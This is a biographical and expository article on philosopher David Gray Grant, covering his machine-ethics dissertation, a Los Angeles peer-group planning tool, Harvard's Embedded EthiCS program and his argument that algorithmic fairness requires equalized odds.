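# David Gray Grant: career and work on fairness, transparency and ethics teaching in machine learning

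## Who is David Gray Grant, and how did he come to the ethics of machine learning?

David Gray Grant is a philosopher at the University of Florida who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, especially the use of software to make decisions about people. Lenders use such software to choose borrowers, courts use it to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and welfare agencies use it to select families for a visit. Throughout his work, Grant asks when an automated decision is fair and what the people who make it owe to the person it concerns. The Jain Family Institute, a research organisation where he held a fellowship, describes his subject in its profile *David Gray Grant* as fairness and transparency in high-stakes decisions about individuals.

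An *automated decision system* is software whose output determines, or helps determine, how an institution treats a particular person. Software that gives a judge a risk score counts, even if the judge may ignore the score. The *decision-subject* is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a defendant. Grant's earliest work in the field used a different term, *artificial agent*, for a software system that selects actions or recommendations without step-by-step human direction. A robot vacuum cleaner is an artificial agent but not an automated decision system. The program at the centre of Grant's dissertation was both.

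### Career

David Gray Grant earned a BA in philosophy from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2005 and held a fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2008–09, according to *David Gray Grant CV* (Grant, 2021). As a graduate student there, he taught justice, bioethics, brain science and the philosophy of mind. From 2014 to 2017 he was a teaching fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, which trains people for public office, mostly for courses on ethics in public life, economic justice and the responsibilities of officials.

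Grant turned to computing in the summer of 2017, when he was a research fellow at the University of Southern California's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society. The centre pairs engineers with social work researchers. In June he gave its staff an overview of ethics and AI, and in July he spoke on the ethics of prevention programs that work through social networks, the subject of his later case study. That year he also joined Embedded EthiCS, Harvard's program for teaching ethics inside computer science courses, as a graduate fellow. He stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow from 2018 to 2020.

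Grant received his PhD from MIT in 2018. *David Gray Grant*, another version of his curriculum vitae, lists his committee as the philosophers Alex Byrne (chair), Tamar Schapiro and Miriam Schoenfield, and the computer scientist Milind Tambe, who had worked on the Southern California project. In February 2018 Grant also became a research fellow in digital ethics at the Jain Family Institute, which now lists him as a senior fellow emeritus. He was an assistant professor at the University of Texas at San Antonio in 2020–21 and moved to the University of Florida in 2021. The university's page *David Grant, Ph.D* still lists him as an assistant professor, teaching "AI, Philosophy, and Society" and "Ethics, Data, and Technology".

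His two main papers both came out in 2023. One defends a standard of equal error rates across groups. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) is about systems whose workings nobody understands. It is sometimes dated 2025 because the journal published it online in August 2023 and in a volume two years later. PhilPeople's running list of the department's publications, *University of Florida Department of Philosophy*, has nothing newer by him.

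### The dissertation and the agential theory

Grant's thesis, *Ethics for artificial agents* (2018), which MIT's library catalogues under "Gray, David Michael", belongs to machine ethics, a small field concerned with how people should design autonomous software. The first chapter sorts out what the field is trying to do and reconstructs a prominent answer to its main question. Grant calls this answer the *agential theory*. It makes two claims:

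- Designers morally ought to build artificial agents that behave only in ways that would be permissible for a human agent.
- People may use only those artificial agents that meet this standard.

The agential theory is appealing because it turns a question philosophers have hardly discussed, what software may do, into one they have argued about for centuries, what people may do. If a nurse may not lie to a patient about a drug, then a hospital should not build or use a chatbot that does. But someone could accept the first of the two claims as an ideal for designers and still reject the second, because they think a flawed tool, used carefully, may do more good than no tool.

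The second chapter covers two versions of the theory. The first assumes that artificial agents are moral agents, beings that can have duties and do wrong. If they are, the human standard needs little further defence, since a designer who builds a lying machine has built a wrongdoer. But the assumption itself needs defence. A program that sorts names into groups doesn't understand what a promise or an injury is, and it is hard to see how it could owe anybody anything.

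The other version drops the assumption and treats the human standard as a rule for the people who build and use the software. This is a more believable view of machines, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour of a program with no duties should have to match what a human's duties would allow, rather than some other standard that protects people better. Grant considers arguments for both versions and rejects both.

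Some simple cases, which are not Grant's own, suggest that rejecting them is right. Certain human permissions depend on facts about humans. A bystander need not run into a burning house, because she might die. A rescue robot has no life to lose, so a robot that stood by would meet the human standard and still be badly designed. The standard can also be too strict. A clerk who opened everybody's letters to remove the junk would wrong the people who wrote them, but few people mind a spam filter doing much the same. A defender can answer that the test is what a human could permissibly do *in the machine's position*, with no life at stake and no curiosity about the letters. That handles both cases, but somebody has to decide which features of the machine's position count. That decision requires a prior view of what machines may do, which the theory was supposed to provide.

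The standard "permissible for a human" also leaves open which human the software should resemble. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent might stand in for the user or worker whose choice it takes over, or for the designer, distributor or regulator behind it, and she argues that the two readings lead to different designs. People making a single choice for themselves are often cautious about risk, and reasonably so, but a manufacturer in effect makes the same choice many thousands of times and has more reason to go by the average outcome.

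### The homeless-youth case

The third chapter of the thesis is a case study from the summer in Los Angeles. Grant retold it for general readers in an online essay, *Machine Ethics, Part One* (Phenomenal World, 2018), and analysed it at length in the last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Social Work*, edited by Tambe and the social work researcher Eric Rice.

Los Angeles County had an estimated 6,000 homeless young people in January 2017, 61% more than a year before. Homeless youth use drugs far more than young people with homes. Researchers at the centre wanted to adapt a school drug-prevention course, Towards No Drug Abuse, for shelters. Their version relied on small groups led by peers, because adolescents pay more attention to one another than to adults in charge.

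Young people can also encourage one another in harmful or antisocial behaviour, a known hazard of group programs called *deviancy training*. Valente, Ritt-Olson and colleagues (2007), in *Peer Acceleration*, had found this with the same course. They randomly assigned 75 classes in 14 alternative high schools, 541 students in all, to the standard course, a peer-led version or neither, and asked about drug use before the course and about a year after it. The peer-led version reduced drug use overall, but it worked mainly for students whose friends did not use drugs. Students with classroom friends who did were more likely to increase their own use. Grant describes the students who did worse as particularly at-risk. The trial's abstract links the harm to their friends' drug use, which makes the result more relevant to his case, because whoever plans the groups controls which students are put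 together.

The centre's researchers therefore built an artificial agent to plan them. It combined a model that predicted how attitudes to drugs would spread through the participants' friendships with an algorithm that searched for the best grouping. The search needed an *optimality criterion*, a rule for what makes one solution better than another. The best grouping was defined as the one with the lowest predicted total of future drug use across all participants. Trying every grouping would be impractical, since thirty people can be divided into six groups of five in more than 10^17 ways.

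The researchers tested the agent on existing data about homeless young people in Los Angeles, using a hypothetical set of participants. It recommended putting the highest-risk participants together in one group and dividing the others among the remaining groups. The model predicted that drug abuse would fall substantially among the lower-risk participants and rise substantially, though by less, among the higher-risk ones.

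This could happen, to use invented numbers, with eight low-risk participants who each have a 30% chance of using drugs in the coming year and four high-risk participants who each have a 60% chance. The expected number of users is 8 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.60 = 4.8. If putting the four high-risk participants together lowered the low-risk figure to 15% and raised the high-risk figure to 80%, the expected number would be 8 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.80 = 4.4. By the agent's criterion that is an improvement, although four people who came for help would be much worse off. Another grouping might help everybody slightly, bringing the figures to 27% and 58%, for a total of 4.48. The agent would still choose the first grouping, because its criterion is the expected total, regardless of how drug use is distributed across individuals.

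### Inside a planner of this kind

Grant does not name the agent, but it was very probably GUIDE or an early version of it. The same centre was developing GUIDE, a group-planning tool, at the time, with Tambe and Rice on the team. Rahmattalabi, Barman Adhikari and colleagues (2019) give the technical account in *Social Network Based Substance Abuse Prevention via Network Modification (A Preliminary Study)*.

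GUIDE's model puts each participant down as a user or a non-user of hard drugs. It then predicts how the groups will change friendships. Two users in the same group form a strong tie, and so do two non-users. A user and a non-user who were strangers form a weak one. Across groups, a tie that involves a user weakens or breaks. The adult running each group counts as an extra non-user, with a weak tie to the users and a strong tie to the non-users. In the team's experiments a strong tie carries three times the weight of a weak one. A non-user's chance of starting is the share of influence on them that comes from users, and a user's chance of stopping is 0.8 times the share that comes from non-users. The tool looks for the grouping that maximises

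$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i (1-B_i)\right]$$

where $B_i$ is 1 if person $i$ uses drugs after the program and 0 otherwise. This is just the expected number of non-users.

These rules are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose twelve strangers, eight of them users, are divided into three groups of four. This proportion is realistic, since 68% were users in some of the team's real networks. The results for each possible mix are as follows.

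| Members of the group | A user's chance of stopping | A non-user's chance of starting | Expected non-users afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 users, 2 non-users | 40% | 25% | 2.30 |
| 3 users, 1 non-user | 20% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 4 users | 8% | – | 0.32 |

Spreading the users as evenly as possible means two groups with three users and one with two, for a total of 4.50 expected non-users. Putting four users together and splitting the rest evenly gives 4.92, and no other division into groups of four gives more, because a fourth user does less damage in a group that already has three than in a more mixed one. This division gets the higher total by giving up on one group, whose members' chance of stopping drops to 8%, when an even spread would have given every user at least 20%.

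This is close to the recommendation Grant reports, but not identical. In GUIDE's model, the worst outcome for a drug user is to keep using, so the abandoned group loses a chance of stopping. But Grant describes a predicted increase in drug abuse among the high-risk participants, which suggests that the agent he saw measured drug use in finer detail.

Such predictions are not reliable enough to justify a planner sacrificing some participants. Rahmattalabi and colleagues report that GUIDE's groupings beat the traditional ones by 20 to 41%, but they measured this in simulations that used the tool's own model of influence. The results also changed between versions. In *Influence Maximization for Social Network Based Substance Abuse Prevention*, Rahmattalabi, Barman Adhikari and colleagues (2018) found that spreading users evenly was a very poor strategy. A year later, the team found that it did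 relatively well among the traditional methods.

### What the team decided

The recommendation made the researchers deeply uncomfortable. It seemed to serve the program's main goal by putting a minority in harm's way, and it went against what the USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society knew about prevention. On its project page, *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Optimize Influence and Minimize Deviancy Training*, the centre says that effective peer groups have to mix low-risk and high-risk youth, and also that it aims to minimize total substance abuse in the network. The agent had found a case in which those two ideas conflict.

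After discussions with Grant, the team concluded that some trades of this kind might be acceptable and others would not be, so the agent needed safeguards before anybody used it in a shelter. Public health does accept some trades, such as a vaccination campaign that may injure a few people to benefit many, but each person vaccinated can usually expect to gain. The high-risk participants were already the worst off, they could expect to lose, and the planners knew in advance who they were.

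In the book chapter, Grant moves from the case to the moral duties involved, including beneficence (the duty to do good to others), then to a framework for resolving conflicts among duties, and then to ways of applying it. One obvious safeguard is to forbid any grouping that leaves a participant at higher risk than no program would. With the invented numbers above, that rule would select the grouping that helps everybody slightly, even though it would result in 0.08 more expected users. Without exceptions, though, the rule would also exclude a plan that did great good but raised one person's risk very slightly, and the team had not wanted to exclude every such trade-off. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, praised the chapter in an endorsement of Tambe and Rice's book as a model for bringing ethics into design from the start. She had a close connection to Grant's work, as a leader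 of the Harvard program that employed him.

If the agent was GUIDE, the published versions do not include the safeguards. The 2019 tool still maximises the total, and its only constraints are that everybody belongs to exactly one group and that groups stay within a size limit. It warns of deviancy training only when the expected number of non-users falls below the starting number, so a plan that harmed four people and helped eight by more would set off no warning. The safeguards may have been added later. Dawson (2018), in *AI Tool Promotes Positive Peer Groups to Tackle Substance Abuse*, reported plans to use the tool in Denver that autumn, and the team was still preparing for deployment in early 2019.

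The case also raises problems for the agential theory. Under the theory, the researchers should ask whether a human social worker could permissibly form those groups, but they were already unsure about that. The theory's second claim is also too broad. If people may use only agents that never propose anything impermissible, then the researchers were wrong to run this one on old data, even though the test hurt nobody and let them discover the problem. A defender could restrict the claim to use on actual participants, but it would still forbid a social worker from consulting a planner whose impermissible suggestions she reliably rejected.

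Grant kept working on standards for artificial agents for some years, and his curriculum vitae from around the start of 2023 lists a paper on them as under review. By then fairness had become his main subject. In November 2018 he gave a talk at Harvard on fair machine learning and moral philosophy. The following April, at Northeastern University, he commented on a paper in which Robert Long argued against requiring equal false-positive rates. For example, a system that predicts reoffending would have to wrongly flag the same share of non-reoffenders in each group. Grant defended a version of this requirement in a 2023 paper.

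## What did Grant do in Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, and does the approach work?

Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded Embedded EthiCS in 2017 to teach ethics within Harvard's ordinary computer science courses, and Grant joined a few months later that year. The program uses short units called *ethics modules*. A philosopher prepares each module with the course's instructor and teaches it in class.

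The program grew out of student demand for two elective courses, "Privacy and Technology" and "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges". Grosz designed the second in 2015 and asked philosophers to teach it with her. By the second year 140 people were competing for 30 places, according to *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2019) recall in *Embedded EthiCS* that teaching the two courses was also a little discouraging, because even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once they had a technical design task.

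A separate ethics course doesn't solve that problem and may make it worse. Simmons worries that such a course presents ethics as something to think about after the "real" computer science is done. She and Grosz wanted students to meet ethical questions repeatedly, in the classes and problem sets where they learn to program, until asking them became a habit. Whether repetition forms the habit is an empirical question, and the team called it a hypothesis from the start.

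### Making a module

Each participating course gets a philosopher, an advanced PhD student or a postdoctoral fellow. The philosopher and the instructor review the course material, preferably before the semester begins, and pick an ethical issue that the technical content raises. The philosopher then chooses readings, develops a case study, leads one or two class meetings and designs an assignment. In a course on designing interactive systems, for example, the issue was whether software companies must design for disabled users, and students had to answer that question for their own final projects.

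Experience showed that the assignment should count towards the grade, even slightly, and that the instructor should attend, because students otherwise treat the module as an optional extra. The instructor's work usually takes about three hours, according to *Embedded EthiCS*. Three or four modules in a term take the philosopher 14 to 20 hours a week.

### Grant's modules

By March 2020 the program's public repository listed 15 modules, three of them under Grant's name, according to a copy on Explore AI Ethics. One is about whether Facebook should suppress fake news. The networks course it belongs to already had a module in spring 2017, before Grant's fellowship began, so somebody else may have written the first version. The second is about whether the victim of a cyberattack may hack the attacker back. The third, for CS 152, an undergraduate course on programming languages, is the closest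 to his dissertation.

Before this module, students learn about *verification*, which means checking that a program meets its design specifications, the stated requirements on how it should behave. *Validation* is the further check that a program built to those specifications does the job people wanted it for. Grant's module introduced *ethical design specifications*, requirements that are meant to keep a program's behaviour morally acceptable, and had students consider how to verify them. Gabor (2023), in *Programming Ethical Performance*, quotes Grant's description and sets out a version that Zachary Gabor adapted for remote teaching in spring 2021. It has four steps:

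1. Identify the stakeholders, meaning everybody the system might affect, and their moral rights and interests.
2. Write rules for the system's behaviour that respect those rights and interests.
3. Verify that the software follows the rules.
4. Validate the system, by checking that its actual performance meets the ethical requirements.

Students tried this on two Microsoft chatbots, a case study that Embedded EthiCS @ Harvard's *CS 152* (2023) dates to the 2018–19 version. Users manipulated the first bot, Tay, into posting discriminatory messages. Microsoft then designed its successor, Zo, to avoid controversial topics, but Zo caused offence in subtler ways. Zo shows why the fourth step is separate from the third, since a bot can obey a rule against controversial topics and still treat people badly because the rule is a poor one. For homework, students imagined that an employer had told them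 to code part of a semi-automated weapon. In Gabor's version, they had to decide how the weapon should behave when its link to the operator failed or lagged, with just war doctrine as a fixed constraint.

The method would have suited the Los Angeles group planner from Grant's case study, though the module does not use that example. A programmer could verify that the software never recommends a grouping that raises anyone's predicted risk. Validation would be harder because the predictions may be wrong.

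The method also has students start by asking what the people affected are entitled to. They don't have to imagine a human in the machine's position, as they would under the agential theory, which Grant had rejected. They still have to decide whose interests take priority in a conflict, and the four steps give little help with that. Gabor also found it hard to limit who counts as a stakeholder, since a multinational company may affect almost everyone in the world. He suggested treating stakeholder status as a matter of degree.

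The hacking-back module has more traditional philosophy. *The Ethics of Hacking Back* (Gibert 2023) describes the version Sophie Gibert taught in fall 2021. She taught that hacking back usually isn't self-defence, though people often defend it that way, so it needs some other justification, such as deterrence or punishment. Students then worked through a case by considering the rights at stake, the likely harms, the likely benefits and the overall verdict. Their problem set on reverse-engineering ended with a fictional employer asking them to destroy an attacker's server. Combining the technical skill and the moral question in one exercise comes close to what the founders had in mind.

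### Grant's role and Jeff Behrends's

In 2017–18 the program took on two PhD students to add modules to ten more courses, and Grant was very probably one of them. As a postdoctoral fellow he led the Embedded EthiCS Teaching Lab, according to *Fair Machine Learning and Moral Philosophy* (2018), a talk announcement from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society. The lab is a weekly seminar where the program's philosophers develop and refine their modules together, so leading it gave him some influence over modules he did not write. The additions to CS 152 from 2018–19 begin with an editorial note by "DGG", presumably Grant.

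He was the second of seven authors on the 2019 paper in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the largest computing society. He was also a collaborator on a $150,000 grant for 2019–20, with Grosz and the roboticist Radhika Nagpal as principal investigators. The money came from the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, a $2.4 million competition backed by Mozilla and three philanthropic funders. According to Harvard Gazette's *Embedded EthiCS wins $150,000 grant* (2019), the grant's purposes included better exercises, a larger public repository and computer science postdocs for the Teaching Lab.

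In spring 2020 Grant and an applied AI researcher taught "Intelligent Systems", one of the two courses that had led to the program. Grant says the course taught students to apply AI to social problems and to handle the ethical difficulties through design. He also supervised four senior theses at Harvard. One evaluated the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, software that a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

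Grant was a central member of the team but did not create the program, which Grosz and Simmons led. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosophy PhD student at Harvard during the pilot, wrote five of the 15 modules in the repository. Her module on machine learning covered formal standards of fairness, the subject of Grant's later paper.

Jeff Behrends, another author of the 2019 paper, later wrote with Grant about opaque systems. He earned his PhD at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, taught at Illinois State University for three years and came to Harvard in 2016, according to the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Jeff Behrends*. His theoretical work is on practical reasons, the considerations that count for or against doing something. He taught "Intelligent Systems" with Grosz, and by 2020 he and Simmons were directing Embedded EthiCS together. He is now a faculty advisor to the program.

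### The pilot surveys

The pilot ran from spring 2017 to spring 2018 and reached 14 courses. The team gave students a short survey after each session. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the magazine paper, reports results from ten surveys in nine of the courses. The table compares CS 152, where the module was probably Grant's, with the lowest and highest results.

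| Statement | Agreed in CS 152 | Lowest of the ten | Highest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session was interesting | 86% | 80% | 100% |
| It was relevant to me | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| It helped me think more clearly about the moral issues | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| It increased my interest in those issues | 81% | 72% | 100% |
| I would like more ethics in future computer science courses | 76% | 73% | 100% |

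These are good ratings for a guest lecture, but some of them probably come from very few people. Grosz and colleagues give percentages without the number of respondents. Every figure for the introductory AI course is a multiple of 20%, as it would be with five respondents, and the figures for a course on economics and computing are all consistent with seven. They also slightly overstate the results in their summary, writing that more than 80% of students wanted further ethics teaching in all but two classes, when three of the ten surveys fell below that.

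The bigger problem is that a student can find a lecture interesting and relevant and still build a discriminatory hiring tool five years later. The surveys had no comparison group or measurement from before the session, and students were judging the clarity of their own thinking. Grosz and colleagues accept that the surveys mainly help assess individual modules. They thought one module was too small an intervention for a useful before-and-after test, and wanted to follow students through their degrees and into their careers.

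### Later studies

Kopec, Magnani and colleagues at Northeastern University, including John Basl, Grant's other co-author on opaque systems, ran the before-and-after test anyway. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students in five courses in fall 2021 for *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. The modules lasted at most two class periods. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both before and after.

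Students' agreement that all technology design involves values at several points rose from 3.87 to 4.21 on a five-point scale, and their agreement that anything the law fully permits is morally permissible fell from 1.80 to 1.61. The other two results are weaker. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose by 0.08, and agreement on the need for experts from several disciplines rose by about the same amount. Scores on a control question also rose by 0.08, though it asked how sure students had been of their major before they enrolled, which a module could not have changed.

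Before the module, 64% of students had already given the strongest possible answer about moral implications, so the scale left little room for improvement. After it, students tended to agree that they had become better at noticing ethical issues and more motivated to address them. They did not think they had become better programmers, which Kopec and colleagues take as evidence that students weren't just saying what the researchers hoped to hear. This evidence is rather weak, because students might exaggerate what they had learned about ethics to please an ethics teacher without also claiming to program better.

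Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto have come closer to addressing the question of habit. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises their three studies. In 2022 they found that two modules in one programming course increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in raising ethical issues. In 2023 they found that more modules were not necessarily better. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) recounts that several modules in one semester raised confidence no more than one did, and that confidence fell between semesters until a later module restored it. This supports Harvard's idea of spreading modules through a degree, but it counts against the "compounding effect" that Grosz and colleagues expected, because repetition seems to maintain the gain without adding to it.

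For the 2024 study, researchers followed students into work placements to see whether the modules had helped them there. The results suggested that the modules can help, though the researchers wanted further assessment. This is the closest anyone has come to evidence about conduct, but it relies on students' self-reports. A stronger test would give people who had and hadn't taken the modules a realistic work task with an ethical problem that nobody points out, and compare how many in each group raise it.

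### Criticism, and the program today

Some Harvard students have been much less impressed than the pilot surveys suggest. In *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article in the student newspaper, Lattman describes a session in an introductory programming course. Around 50 of the nearly 200 students in the course came. She learned that she would be responsible for foreseeable harm, but not how to foresee it or what to do if a manager ordered it. One student told her that the answers were usually obvious in advance, and another called the program almost "performative". Others she interviewed had enjoyed the sessions.

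A handful of interviews can't show what most students think, but the attendance figure matters because a survey of those in the room misses the three-quarters who stayed away. The complaint about obvious answers also fits the Northeastern data, in which most students already agreed that ethics was important. If students mainly lack the skill to predict harm or the nerve to object to it, a lecture on the meaning of responsibility won't help them much. Grant's CS 152 module does better here because it teaches students a procedure they can apply. Simmons replied to Lattman that feedback had been extremely positive, that modules could reach far more students than team-taught seminars, and that the real measure would be graduates' work in industry, which would take time to assess.

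Another objection, which *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) takes from earlier critics, is that teaching ethics case by case leaves students without a general framework for new situations. The pilot is vulnerable to this objection because it covered Mill on censorship in one course and theories of discrimination in another, and students would not necessarily take both.

Harvard's team wrote that a program needs money for teaching assistants and postdocs, including senior ones to train the rest. Kopec and colleagues think this is somewhat exaggerated. Northeastern had no philosophy PhD students, and two permanent teachers ran its modules in the time they would have spent on one ordinary course, often with little help from the computer science instructors. The study did not compare the two models, so it shows that a cheaper program can achieve something but not whether it does as well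 as Harvard's.

Matthew Kopec, who led that study, now directs Embedded EthiCS. He told the Harvard Gazette that the founders once had to work hard to persuade computer scientists to take part, but that since ChatGPT's release, demand has exceeded what the program can supply. The Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes a workaround for CS50, Harvard's huge introductory course, where philosophers have helped add short explanations and reflection questions to the problem sets. This reaches everyone who does the homework but gives up live discussion. Hacking back was still on the syllabus in November 2025.

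Harvard has helped Stanford, Toronto, the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln start programs, and has helped nine Hispanic-serving institutions pilot their own. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) finds that Harvard's own modules over seven years are concentrated in some subfields. The modules closest to theoretical computer science deal with cryptography, algorithms and matching mechanisms, and none covers the standard undergraduate material on the theory of computation.

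## Why does Grant hold that fairness requires equalized odds?

American courts use a program called COMPAS in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against their later records and called the program biased against black people. Grant's paper *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness*, which the journal *Synthese* published in 2023, defends equalized odds, the standard behind that complaint, but changes what counts as an error.

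### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the resulting error rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share scored as high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share scored as low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

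COMPAS does not take race as an input. Its maker, then called Northpointe, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Outside researchers added that black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at about the same rate. As Hedden (2021) observes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the critics and the defenders were applying different standards. The two that matter most here are:

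- **Equalized odds:** false-positive rates and false-negative rates are equal across groups. A false-positive rate is the share of people *without* the predicted feature whom the system flags. A false-negative rate is the share of people *with* it whom the system misses.
- **Calibration within groups:** a given risk score corresponds to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group. Hedden's version adds that the frequency must match the score, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend.

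COMPAS roughly meets the calibration standard but clearly fails equalized odds. *Reevaluating COMPAS* (2023) repeats this finding. COMPAS fails equalized odds because the two groups have different *base rates*, meaning the share of each group that has the feature being predicted. In Broward County, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These figures are based on arrests or charges, not crimes, and both Grant and Long warn that unequal policing may make black defendants seem riskier than they are.

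Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in Group 1 and 20 in Group 2 will reoffend. In each group, a system flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of everyone else, so it satisfies equalized odds.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Others flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

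A flag is much less reliable in Group 2, because more people who don't reoffend can be flagged by mistake. Strictly, the last row compares *predictive values*, the counterpart of calibration for yes-or-no predictions. For flags to be right 80% of the time in Group 2 as well, while still catching 16 reoffenders, the system could wrongly flag only 4 of the other 80 people, a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 20% in Group 1.

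Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict for risk scores, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved one for yes-or-no predictions. The standards are compatible only if base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. So anyone who thinks fairness requires equalized odds has to explain why it doesn't also require calibration.

### Grant's revised criterion

Grant is concerned with *procedural fairness*, which is fairness in how an institution reaches its decisions rather than in who gets what. ProPublica counted a prediction as an error when it did not match what later happened. Grant instead judges errors by whether the person was qualified for the better treatment at the time of the decision. He holds that a procedure should be equally likely to misclassify qualified people in every relevant group, and that the same should be true for unqualified people.

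Some qualifications are *categorical*, meaning they are plain facts about the person. A defendant on trial either committed the crime or didn't. Other qualifications are *dispositional*, meaning they depend on how likely the person is to behave in some way. A defendant qualifies for pretrial release if the risk of reoffending is low enough. Grant sets aside how low the risk must be, and assumes for simplicity that courts may sometimes detain people because of their risk.

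The revision matters in dispositional cases. If a court releases a hundred people who each have a 5% chance of reoffending, about five will reoffend. ProPublica's method counts those five as false negatives. On Grant's view, the court classified all hundred correctly, since all were low-risk when it decided. Grant also quotes the bank robber Willie Sutton, who wrote that he enjoyed robbing banks so much that he was soon looking for the next job. Someone like Sutton would be high-risk at his hearing even if he then fell ill and never robbed again.

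This only works if there is a fact about how risky a person is. Grant therefore interprets the probabilities as *objective chances*, which events have regardless of anyone's evidence about them. He uses objective chances throughout. Hedden accepts them for coin flips, but when no real chance is involved he prefers the probabilities that a reasonable, well-informed person would assign. For Grant, whether a person qualifies is settled at the time of decision, but how the procedure will classify them still involves chance, because even a deterministic program can run on hardware that malfunctions or use badly collected data.

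His case for objective chances draws on medicine, where most generalisations are probabilistic and doctors can be wrong about a patient's risk. He also compares his view with Holly Smith's argument that subjective moral theories can't explain why people have a duty to gather evidence before acting. A court that knows nothing about a defendant may reasonably assign an average risk and still be wrong about that defendant. Philosophers disagree about what the objective chance of a human action could be, and Grant leaves this open because several theories would suit his purpose. This is a significant gap, because if a person's chance depends on how specifically they are described, then whether they qualified for release depends on that too.

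### Cases and evidence

Grant supports the criterion mainly with judgements about cases, and criminal trials are a clear example. Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil hold that innocent defendants should not face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparable charges. This very plausible principle is close to half of equalized odds, applied to a categorical qualification. An innocent man facing a higher risk would get little comfort from learning that convictions in his group are as reliable as those in every other group.

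In another of Grant's cases, researchers have an algorithm that makes predictions about poor claimants. He allows that the researchers might wrong the claimants simply by believing the predictions, but whether anyone believes the predictions is not a feature of the algorithm. He also acknowledges that intuitions favour equalized odds most strongly when the group that does worse is socially marginalised. The cases are therefore weaker evidence for a general rule, since the intuitions may partly be responses to marginalisation.

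Grant describes one way marginalised people lose out, which he calls *evidentiary unfairness*. Marginalisation tends to produce evidence that people lack a qualification even when they have it. Some accepted risk factors for reoffending in effect measure economic opportunity, so a court that relies on them will presumably overestimate the risk of a low-risk defendant from a poor neighbourhood. An employer who looks at the prestige of an applicant's university, or a lender who looks at wealth, can make the same kind of mistake.

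This can happen even when decision-makers are careful and unprejudiced. Hinsch (2026) notes in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that employers have a legitimate interest in reliable signs of future performance and can reasonably use observable features that predict it. Grant can agree that the employer is reasonable and still call the procedure unfair, because his standard depends on what applicants are actually like. Grant and the defenders of calibration perhaps disagree most about whether an institution can be unfair while making the best use of its evidence.

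### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden tries to show that equalized odds can't be a requirement of fairness by describing a perfectly fair algorithm that violates it. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No method could predict better, and the algorithm doesn't take the room into account.

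Room A has 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. Hedden supposes that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, which gives ten heads in each room. The base rates are therefore equal, yet the error rates differ if one counts by how the coins land:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Tails people predicted to be heads (false positives) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
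| Heads people predicted to be tails (false negatives) | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| People whose coin favours tails, classified as favouring heads | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| People whose coin favours heads, classified as favouring tails | 0 of 12 | 0 of 10 |

The last two rows use Grant's way of counting errors. Someone with a 0.6 coin is disposed towards heads, and a tails result doesn't change that. The algorithm classifies everyone correctly, so it satisfies his criterion. Grant adds that a categorical version of the case is impossible, because the relevant chances would all be 0% or 100%.

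This is a good answer to Hedden's example, but it depends on the labels. Defendants have no labels stating their true risk, and the difficulty partly returns once a procedure has to estimate that risk.

The difficulty is *infra-marginality*, the effect that people far from the decision threshold have on error rates. Room A does better on the usual count because its coins are mostly clear cases, while all of Room B's are close to 0.5. Grant's count removes the problem when the algorithm uses the true chances. But suppose a court detains anyone it estimates to have a risk above 50%, and its estimates can be wrong by ten points in either direction. If the qualified people in one group all have a 20% risk and those in another all have a 45% risk, the court will release all the qualified people in the first group but detain some in the second by mistake. The court estimates risk equally well in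 both groups and still violates Grant's criterion. The second group arguably bears too many of the mistakes, but it's harder to say that the court treated its members unfairly because of their group.

### Base rate tracking

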